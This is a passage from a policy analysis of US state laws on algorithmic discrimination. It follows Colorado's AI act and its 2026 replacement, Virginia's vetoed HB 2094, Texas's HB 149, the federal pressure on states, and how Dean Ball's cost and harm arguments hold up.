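- It uses the system only for purposes that the developer has disclosed.
- It gives consumers any comparable assessment that the developer has supplied.

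The pricing model would probably fail the first condition if the AI built it from the practice's own patient records, as Ball seems to intend. It could also fail the second, since a developer of general-purpose models might not list dental pricing among the intended uses. The dentist may therefore still have to write an assessment, though only for pricing, the most ambitious use of the AI.

Rice and colleagues report that at a hearing on SB 2, the Connecticut bill that Colorado followed, Connecticut Senator Maroney said this relief answered the concerns of small businesses with limited resources. These businesses often use off-the-shelf products, such as hiring tools, which can treat people unfairly as easily in a small office as in a large one. Rice and colleagues contrast his reasoning with the Federal Trade Commission's action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used off-the-shelf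 AI without adequate testing or monitoring.

A separate exemption for health care probably would not help the dentist. It covers organizations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, for AI-generated health-care recommendations that a provider must take action to carry out and that are "not considered to be high risk". A forecast that a patient will need a crown might qualify, but a price is not a health-care recommendation. Rice and colleagues also find it unclear whether "high risk" has the act's usual meaning here. If it does, the exemption removes almost no duties, because most of the act's duties apply only to high-risk systems.

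One reader commented under the essay that the dentist should not be adopting the system. The reader called it "totally crazy" to change a business that much without understanding the system, and added that even if an impact assessment was a bad check, having no required check was bad too. Ball's dentist has the same doubts, wondering whether the machine made mistakes and whether she can trust it. But Colorado's assessment would settle few of these doubts because it is mainly about discrimination, so she could complete it properly and still install software that gets the bills wrong.

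Another reader suggested that the AI itself could check its effects on protected groups, perhaps once a year, and propose remedies. Colorado's act would have allowed this, since it requires a yearly review for discrimination but doesn't prescribe a method.

### Effects inside larger firms

Ball expects larger firms to respond by centralizing control of AI under management, leaving employees and teams little or no room to experiment. Committees would review each proposed use, and their members' complaints and fears about jobs would make the firm more cautious than the law required. Once a firm had a plan, it would stick to it too long, because any change could mean new paperwork. It might also monitor how employees use AI, and perhaps how they use their computers in general.

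Finally, he predicts slower adoption across the economy. He relies on Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread and argues that central plans hinder the spread of general-purpose technologies. Ding also argues that economies that are good at spreading new technologies outperform those that only invent them.

Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, so nobody could observe these effects there. The predictions about control and monitoring are still plausible. A recruiter at the Denver trucking company could paste 400 applications into a chatbot and ask for the best twenty. The company would be using a high-risk AI system that nobody had assessed, and management could prevent this only by restricting or monitoring what recruiters do. Older hiring software did not pose this problem, because somebody had to buy and install it.

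But existing civil rights law already gives the company a reason to watch its recruiters, because it can be liable for whom they reject. The prediction of rigid plans is weaker, because one assessment may cover a set of comparable systems and many changes would not require a new one. As for slower adoption, most office uses of AI, such as drafting emails or writing code, involve no decision about a consumer and would need no assessment, though cautious lawyers might still treat them as if they needed one.

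In his earlier essay, Ball had compared these assessments to the environmental reviews that the United States has required of large construction projects since the 1970s, arguing that both presume a project is harmful until its owner shows otherwise. The comparison is only partly fair. Colorado's act requires an analysis of "whether" a system poses a risk of discrimination, and a company doesn't need approval to go ahead. But a manager who rejects applicants without an automated system doesn't have to write an assessment, so the paperwork does favor human decisions over automated ones.

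Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, written by a legal scholar, criticizes impact assessments from the opposite direction. It argues that this kind of regulation takes the use of AI for granted and tries to improve the technology, when regulators should sometimes ask whether anyone should use it at all.

### What compliance would cost

Writing in Hyperdimensional in February 2025, Ball estimated the bills' costs. Because the bills resembled the EU's AI Act, he used an estimate of that act's costs from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. He reported that the European act could add as much as 17% to a company's spending on AI, which was a misreading, and that CEPS thought 5% to 15% more usual, which was probably a misreading too.

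The 17% figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which CEPS and two consulting firms wrote for the European Commission. For an average AI system worth €170,000, or about $200,000, the study estimates that a company would spend €29,277 a year, or 17.22% of the system's value, to meet five requirements: €2,763 on training data, €4,390 on records, €3,627 on providing information, €7,764 on human oversight and €10,733 on robustness and accuracy.

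That rate applies only to high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed to be one in ten, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. They expected costs to be about 36% lower by 2025 after accounting for existing practice and learning over time.

Before Ball, the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, also applied the 17% to all AI spending. It concluded in 2021 that the act would cost Europe more than €30 billion. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by the team behind the study, says that this "grossly exaggerates" the cost. It also gives the range of 5% to 15%, but as the share of AI systems that the Commission expected to be high-risk. Ball seems to have mistaken this share for a rate of cost.

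The difference is large. Suppose a company has ten AI systems worth $200,000 each, and one of them, a hiring tool, is high-risk:

| Estimate | Applies to | Rate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's upper figure | $2,000,000 | 17% | $340,000 |
| Ball's usual range | $2,000,000 | 5% to 15% | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| Renda and colleagues, company starting from nothing | $200,000 | 17.22% | about $34,400 |
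| The same after the 36% reduction | $200,000 | about 11% | about $22,000 |

The last figure is 1.1% of the value of the company's AI systems. For Ball's 5%, the low end of his range, to be right, about 29% of the systems by value would have to be high-risk, or about 45% after the reduction. He wrote that the bills would be among the most significant technology policies of his lifetime even at 5%, but the study does not support that estimate.

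Ball has a reasonable point about the date. Renda and colleagues finished their study in April 2021, before ChatGPT, when most AI systems had one narrow purpose. A general-purpose model could give a company many more high-risk uses, and CEPS accepted that researchers could dispute the assumption of one in ten. Some companies would also face much higher costs than the average. If the hiring tool were a company's only AI system, the full 17% rate would apply to all of its AI. That rate is a yearly cost as a share of the system's full value, so over three years the company would spend more than half of what the tool was worth if the cost did not fall.

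The European estimate is a rough guide to the cost of the state bills. More than a third of it is for robustness and accuracy, including security tests that Colorado's act does not require. It excludes lawyers' and consultants' fees, which burden small companies without legal staff the most. It also counts labor at €32 an hour, which most experts at one of the study's workshops thought too low for AI specialists, and it does not cover the appeals that Colorado would have given to rejected applicants. Colorado does not require outside certification, which the study estimated separately for Europe.

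Ball also expected American companies to face more lawsuits than European ones, "especially in states like Virginia and New Mexico", where he said anyone could sue under these bills. He was wrong about HB 2094, the bill that Virginia's legislature passed that month. Only the attorney general could have enforced it, as in Colorado.

### How common the harm is

Ball weighed these costs against a harm he considered modest. His main evidence was a Washington Post survey of police departments, which found eight false arrests due to faulty facial recognition. He compared these with "thousands of arrests" and noted that the authorities dropped the charges in all eight cases. He knew of no study comparing the software's errors with the errors police make without it, but said he would bet that the software does better.

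The count of eight false arrests from facial recognition is weak evidence about the state bills. It includes only the cases that reporters could find, so the true number may be higher. More importantly, Colorado's list of consequential decisions does not include arrests. Even with an exact count of false arrests, a legislator would learn little about software that screens tenants or job applicants.

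Ball's other example is more relevant but helps his argument less. Hospitals used a machine-learning system trained on historical data to recommend care for patients. Hospitals and insurers had generally spent less on Black patients, so the system recommended less care for them. Ball calls the system poorly designed but doubts that it justifies importing the AI Act. Yet this is the same kind of failure as the bank's skewed loan records, where he granted that a check made sense. An assessment that covered what the training data measured would have had a good chance of catching it. A flawed hospital system can also affect every patient it scores, while each false arrest harms one person.

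Neither Ball nor his opponents offer a figure for how often algorithms discriminate in the decisions these bills cover. The lawsuits against Workday and SafeRent show that the problem exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is, because people who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to sue.

### Acting before or after the harm

Ball argued that companies often find discrimination while testing a system, and that if they find it later, existing consumer protection and civil rights law can deal with it. He thought the bills were new in that they tried to prevent discrimination before it happened.

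Supporters saw the main advantage of impact assessments as making companies look for problems themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that backed Colorado's act, argues that this is better than "doing nothing until an individual" comes forward. As Kim and Eisler point out, applicants often do not know that an algorithm rejected them, so the people with the most reason to complain may never do so.

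A notice would address that ignorance more directly than an assessment that stays in a company's files. Colorado's legislature eventually took roughly this view. According to the law firm Ogletree, the act's replacement requires notices before a system is used and after an adverse outcome, but no impact assessments. However, each notice covers only one applicant's decision, and somebody has to compare results across applicants to see whether software rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

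Colorado's assessment would not have reliably made companies do that. As Rice and colleagues note, the act specified no tests or audits, and civil society groups feared that companies would simply declare their systems free of discrimination. A careful company would have learned something from the exercise, but its document could have looked much like a careless company's.

This is partly why EFF also wanted individuals to be able to sue. It argued that no agency has the resources to pursue every violation. It also argued that people in Illinois and Texas have similar biometric privacy rights on paper, but people in Illinois have far more privacy in practice because they can sue. EFF also warned that the act's presumption of reasonable care might make a victim's own discrimination claim harder to prove. This was less convincing, because the act limits that presumption to cases brought by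 the attorney general.

Some supporters of preventive duties opposed these bills. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) considered regulation of such systems an "urgent need", but it welcomed the veto of HB 2094 in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025). EPIC thought the bill had so many loopholes that it would have been almost meaningless in practice.

### Ball's two amendments

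Ball ended the December essay with two changes that he considered the easiest way to improve the bills. He proposed that legislators exempt all generative foundation models, meaning general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, and define algorithmic discrimination by intent instead of disparate impact.

The scope of the exemption for foundation models is unclear. If it covered only the companies that build the models, the dentist would still have the same paperwork. If it covered everyone who uses them, the dentist would be exempt, but so would a recruiter who asks a chatbot to pick the best twenty applicants. A competitor that bought dedicated scoring software for the same task would still have to write an assessment, and so would have a good reason to switch to the chatbot.

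Ball's own evidence also counts against the broader version. In his earlier essay, he acknowledged that language models have labeled speakers of African American Vernacular English as "unintelligent" or "criminals", and that some research finds such biases even after training meant to reduce them. Colorado's partial exemption for chatbots handles this better because it depends on how the model is used, and ends once a chatbot influences a consequential decision.

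Governor Jared Polis supported the intent amendment. When he signed the act, he urged Colorado's legislature to refocus it on intentional discrimination. The amendment would not have legalized disparate impact, since existing civil rights law would still apply. But it would have removed most of the reason for writing assessments, as Ball recognized a month later when he wrote about HB 1709. The bank in his opening example did not intend to discriminate, so under his amendment the act would no longer cover the skewed loan records that he agreed were worth checking.

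## What happened to the bills

### Virginia's veto

The Virginia Senate passed HB 2094 by 21 votes to 19 on February 19, 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. The bill would have been the second state law of its kind, after Colorado's. It passed the legislature along party lines in only 60 days, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025).

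Youngkin wrote that the bill would harm job creation, investment and the supply of new technology in Virginia. Quinlan reports in *Virginia governor vetoes AI discrimination bill that would have protected consumers* that he also cited his January 2024 executive order and an AI task force as safeguards the state already had. The order was a poor substitute for the bill because it set guidelines for how state agencies use AI and did not cover private landlords or employers.

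The sponsor, Delegate Michelle Maldonado, said she was disappointed and that the bill would have ensured nobody could use AI to discriminate in areas such as housing and health care. That overstated the bill, which required only reasonable care and did not cover decisions that a human had meaningfully considered. She had offered to keep negotiating the text before the bill was due to take effect in 2026. In an interview the week before the veto, she said she was ready to introduce it again the next year.

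Like EPIC, Consumer Reports found the bill too weak. Its policy analyst Grace Gedye said many companies could have evaded the law. The bill's text supports their criticism. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 19 kinds of technology that the bill excluded by default. It also notes a clause protecting internal operations "reasonably aligned with the expectations of the consumer". A bank could describe much of its lending that way.

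R Street had opposed HB 2094 for building on the European Union's "failed regulatory model", and Ball made the same argument. CSIS finds that the drafters also borrowed the EU's rules on labeling AI-generated content, but it considers the differences much larger than the similarities. The European act sets nine requirements for each high-risk system and ten more for the company that provides it, while Virginia's bill had two obligations for developers and three for deployers. The bill borrowed European wording but left out most of the European burdens, which is another reason to distrust Ball's use of European cost estimates.

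### Texas starts over

Capriglione had given up on HB 1709 earlier in March 2025. He replaced it with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 and which has been in force since January 1, 2026.

HB 149 dropped the parts that Texas had taken from Colorado. A private company no longer has to work out whether its software is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, because the duty of care and the impact assessments that depended on the answer are gone. These parts remained, mostly in a weaker form:

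- **Discrimination:** Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact alone does not prove that intent.
- **Other prohibited uses:** The law forbids systems meant to encourage people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes. The ban on child sexual abuse material now covers only systems made solely for that purpose, so it no longer threatens general image generators.
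- **Government:** State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.
- **The council and the sandbox:** The Texas AI Council survived without the power to make binding rules, and the sandbox for testing AI systems stayed.
- **Enforcement:** Only the attorney general can sue, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

According to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, a discrimination claim under HB 149 requires both intent and an adverse outcome. If the trucking company were in Texas, its software could mark down women with gaps in employment without breaking this law, as long as nobody intended it to. The women could still sue under older employment law, which HB 149 does not repeal. The new provision adds little for employers, since deliberate discrimination in hiring was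 already illegal.

### Federal pressure

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Ball had helped draft. The plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and limit the funding if those rules would make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

President Trump went further in an executive order in December 2025. The order calls for a national standard and a task force that may sue states over AI laws it considers too burdensome, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). The order also directs the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

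Virginia had about $1.48 billion of that funding at stake. Abigail Spanberger had replaced Youngkin as governor by the 2026 session, but most AI bills never reached her. Many stalled in a House committee chaired by Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat, who required that bills not conflict with the state's consumer data law, cost the state much money or clash with Trump's order. Hayes turned his own bill, on certifying trustworthy AI providers, into a study, as he explained in Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). One AI bill that passed calls for the education department to collect data on AI in schools and develop guidance.

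Maldonado had a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. The committee put it off until 2027, even though Trump's order allows states to regulate child safety. She noted that the White House had sent a warning to Utah, a Republican state, about a bill that also concerned child safety. Most of the legislators whose bills failed blamed the order, but VPM News also quotes Hayes saying that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, so he might have stopped some of them without the order.

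### Colorado replaces its act

In Colorado, the legislature could not resolve the disagreements that had defeated the AI task force. Efforts to amend the Colorado AI Act failed in the regular session of 2025. Governor Polis called a special session that August, but the competing bills stalled there too. Days before the session closed, Senator Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, proposed delaying its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and the legislature agreed. Polis then convened a new working group of technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

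Before they finished, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026. Its complaint makes six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI argued that the act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected to an exemption in the definition of algorithmic discrimination for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

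The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. This was the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its complaint, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It reasoned that an AI system's outputs will inevitably differ between groups, so deployers afraid of liability will adjust their systems by race and sex until the differences disappear.

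The government went further than Ball, who objected to liability without intent. It claimed that the duty to prevent unintended discrimination would itself make companies discriminate. This argument depends on treating every disparity as a liability risk, but the act covered only unlawful disparities and required only reasonable care. Some cautious companies might still have made adjustments to avoid disparities.

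No court has ruled on these claims. The parties agreed to pause the case, and on May 14, 2026, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. The two laws compare as follows:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision |
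| Fields | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing state discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's internal work | Risk program, impact assessment, yearly review | None of these |
| Notice before use | Purpose of the system and nature of the decision | Short notice, which may be a prominent public one |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, data used, correction, appeal to a human | Description of the decision and the technology's role, correction, human review on request |
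| Small deployers | Relief below 50 employees | No exemption by size |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The trucking company in Denver would no longer have to check whether its software treats women unfairly, though it could still be liable if the software did. Its main new task would be handling requests from the 380 applicants the software screened out.

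The new law covers more kinds of technology than the old one. Arnold & Porter point out that a system no longer has to infer anything from its inputs to be covered, so a scoring tool with fixed rules may count. The law also covers very small businesses. Ball's dentist would not have to write an impact assessment, but she might have to notify patients about her pricing model. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that prices count only if they are reasonably likely to materially restrict someone's access to care. A modest price increase probably would not count.

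SB 26-189 removed the assessments that Ball had objected to most, but did not adopt his proposal to define discrimination by intent. It partly addressed his concern about general-purpose models. A developer is not liable for discrimination that results when a deployer uses its technology in a way the developer did not intend. The law also divides fault between developer and deployer according to their responsibility, and voids contracts that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to someone else.

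### The rules for January 2027

The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and leaves the meaning of "materially influence" largely to the attorney general, Phil Weiser. The statute requires only that the output be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Weiser's office must adopt rules before the act takes effect. The office published a first draft on August 11, 2026, and a revised draft on October 6, then held a hearing on October 26. It had not published final rules by early December.

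The October draft presumes material influence if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and made a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who reads a file carefully and happens to agree with the software would trigger the presumption.

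That is true, but the company could rebut it by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. The trucking company could not show this for its 380 rejected applicants, because nobody read their files. It might argue that reading only the top twenty was a consistently applied cutoff, which the draft also accepts as a ground for rebuttal. The presumption seems reasonable for a dispute in which only the company knows what the recruiter did. The drawback is that careful companies will have to keep records of their recruiters' reasoning, which would bring back some of the paperwork that the legislature removed.

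The Chamber also opposed a requirement to name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers and employers, and asked for at least twelve months to comply once the rules were final. EPIC and two other consumer groups complained in October that the draft would still let deployers avoid responsibility. The argument over how much influence software must have is the same one Colorado's task force failed to settle in January 2025.

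Weiser's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that the statement does not bind the office, and asked for a grace period in the rules.

Companies may already have a grace period because of xAI's lawsuit. The court order of April 27, 2026, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, also covers any law passed in that session to replace the old act. xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to request a preliminary injunction. He cannot investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If he adopts the rules at the end of December, xAI can wait until late January to file, and the court will rule after that. SB 26-189 will probably be in effect for weeks or months before he can enforce it.

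### The FTC's proposed statement

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argues that state laws may pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, and that doing so without disclosure could deceive consumers and violate federal law. It acknowledges that Colorado has rewritten its act, but says that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal law may override it.

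The argument that Colorado's law conflicts with federal law was easier to make against the old act, which gave companies a separate duty to prevent discrimination. SB 26-189 relies on discrimination law that already applied to employers and lenders. If that law puts enough pressure on companies to conflict with federal law, much of ordinary state civil rights law conflicts with it too whenever a company uses AI. A policy statement is only an agency's view of the law, so a court would have to decide whether Colorado's act can stand.

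The FTC took comments on the statement until the end of July. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the agency to withdraw it because the government should not make itself "the arbiter of truth". No final version had appeared by early December. Arnold & Porter advises companies to prepare for Colorado's law in the meantime.

### Ball's forecast

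In his February 2025 essay, Ball predicted that within a year or two AI would be the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history. He listed ten states with pending measures, but Pluribus News reported that the government affairs firm MultiState had found algorithmic discrimination bills in sixteen states that year, not counting Virginia and Texas. By the time of Youngkin's veto, the bills in five of those sixteen states were dead or appeared to be.

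No other state appears to have enacted a law on Colorado's original model since then. Connecticut passed a narrower act in 2026 that deals with discrimination mainly in employment. An employer cannot defend itself by saying that the software made the decision, but a court can consider the employer's efforts to test for bias. The act also regulates chatbots and protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI.

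California instead adopted rules under its consumer privacy law, and companies must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 1, 2027. That part applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when the technology makes a significant decision without real human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's new law is broader because it also covers technology that only guides or assists a decision. But California requires companies to offer people an alternative to the automated process or an appeal to a human, with exceptions for some hiring tools.

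Ball's prediction was wrong about algorithmic discrimination bills. The bills he was warning about mostly failed, and the one that had become law was gone before anyone had to comply with it. His broader prediction is harder to judge, because there is no agreed way to measure which technology is the most heavily regulated and his two years end in February 2027. States have kept passing other AI laws, including one on chatbots in Colorado.

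### How much Ball and FAI mattered

A predicted harm can also fail to occur because people heeded the warning. The best evidence that they did comes from Texas, where within two months of the draft Ball had attacked, HB 1709 dropped its ban on inferring emotions. HB 149 defined discrimination by intent three months after he proposed that definition.

Neither change can be traced to Ball with any confidence. Governor Polis had called for the same focus on intent in May 2024, seven months before Ball did. HB 149 also left out Ball's other proposed amendment, an exemption for general-purpose models. Many of his arguments were common among the bill's opponents. The coalition letter against the Texas draft, which FAI did not sign, warned of compliance costs and harm to open-source projects. One signatory, Americans for Tax Reform president Grover Norquist, recommended Utah's lighter approach instead.

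The Virginia Senate passed HB 2094 about a week after Ball's February essay. The US Chamber of Commerce, R Street and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress all opposed the bill, and Youngkin could see from the party-line vote that his fellow Republicans opposed it too. Pluribus News describes the campaign against the state bills without mentioning Ball or FAI. Scherer, who wanted stronger bills, told the outlet that nobody had expected a state like Texas to pass strong AI regulation that year anyway.

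FAI had access to the people who made these decisions through its panel with Capriglione and its members on the Virginia governor's task force. Youngkin cited a state AI task force's ongoing work on the subject in his veto statement, but he did not say that the task force had recommended a veto.

Ball's most direct connection to the later events is his government job. The Action Plan proposed using federal money to discourage restrictive state laws, and Trump's order applied that idea to broadband funding and helped stop most of Virginia's AI bills in 2026. Ball was one of several people who worked on the plan, and it is not public who wrote the passage on state laws. He had been back at FAI for about four months when Trump signed the order.
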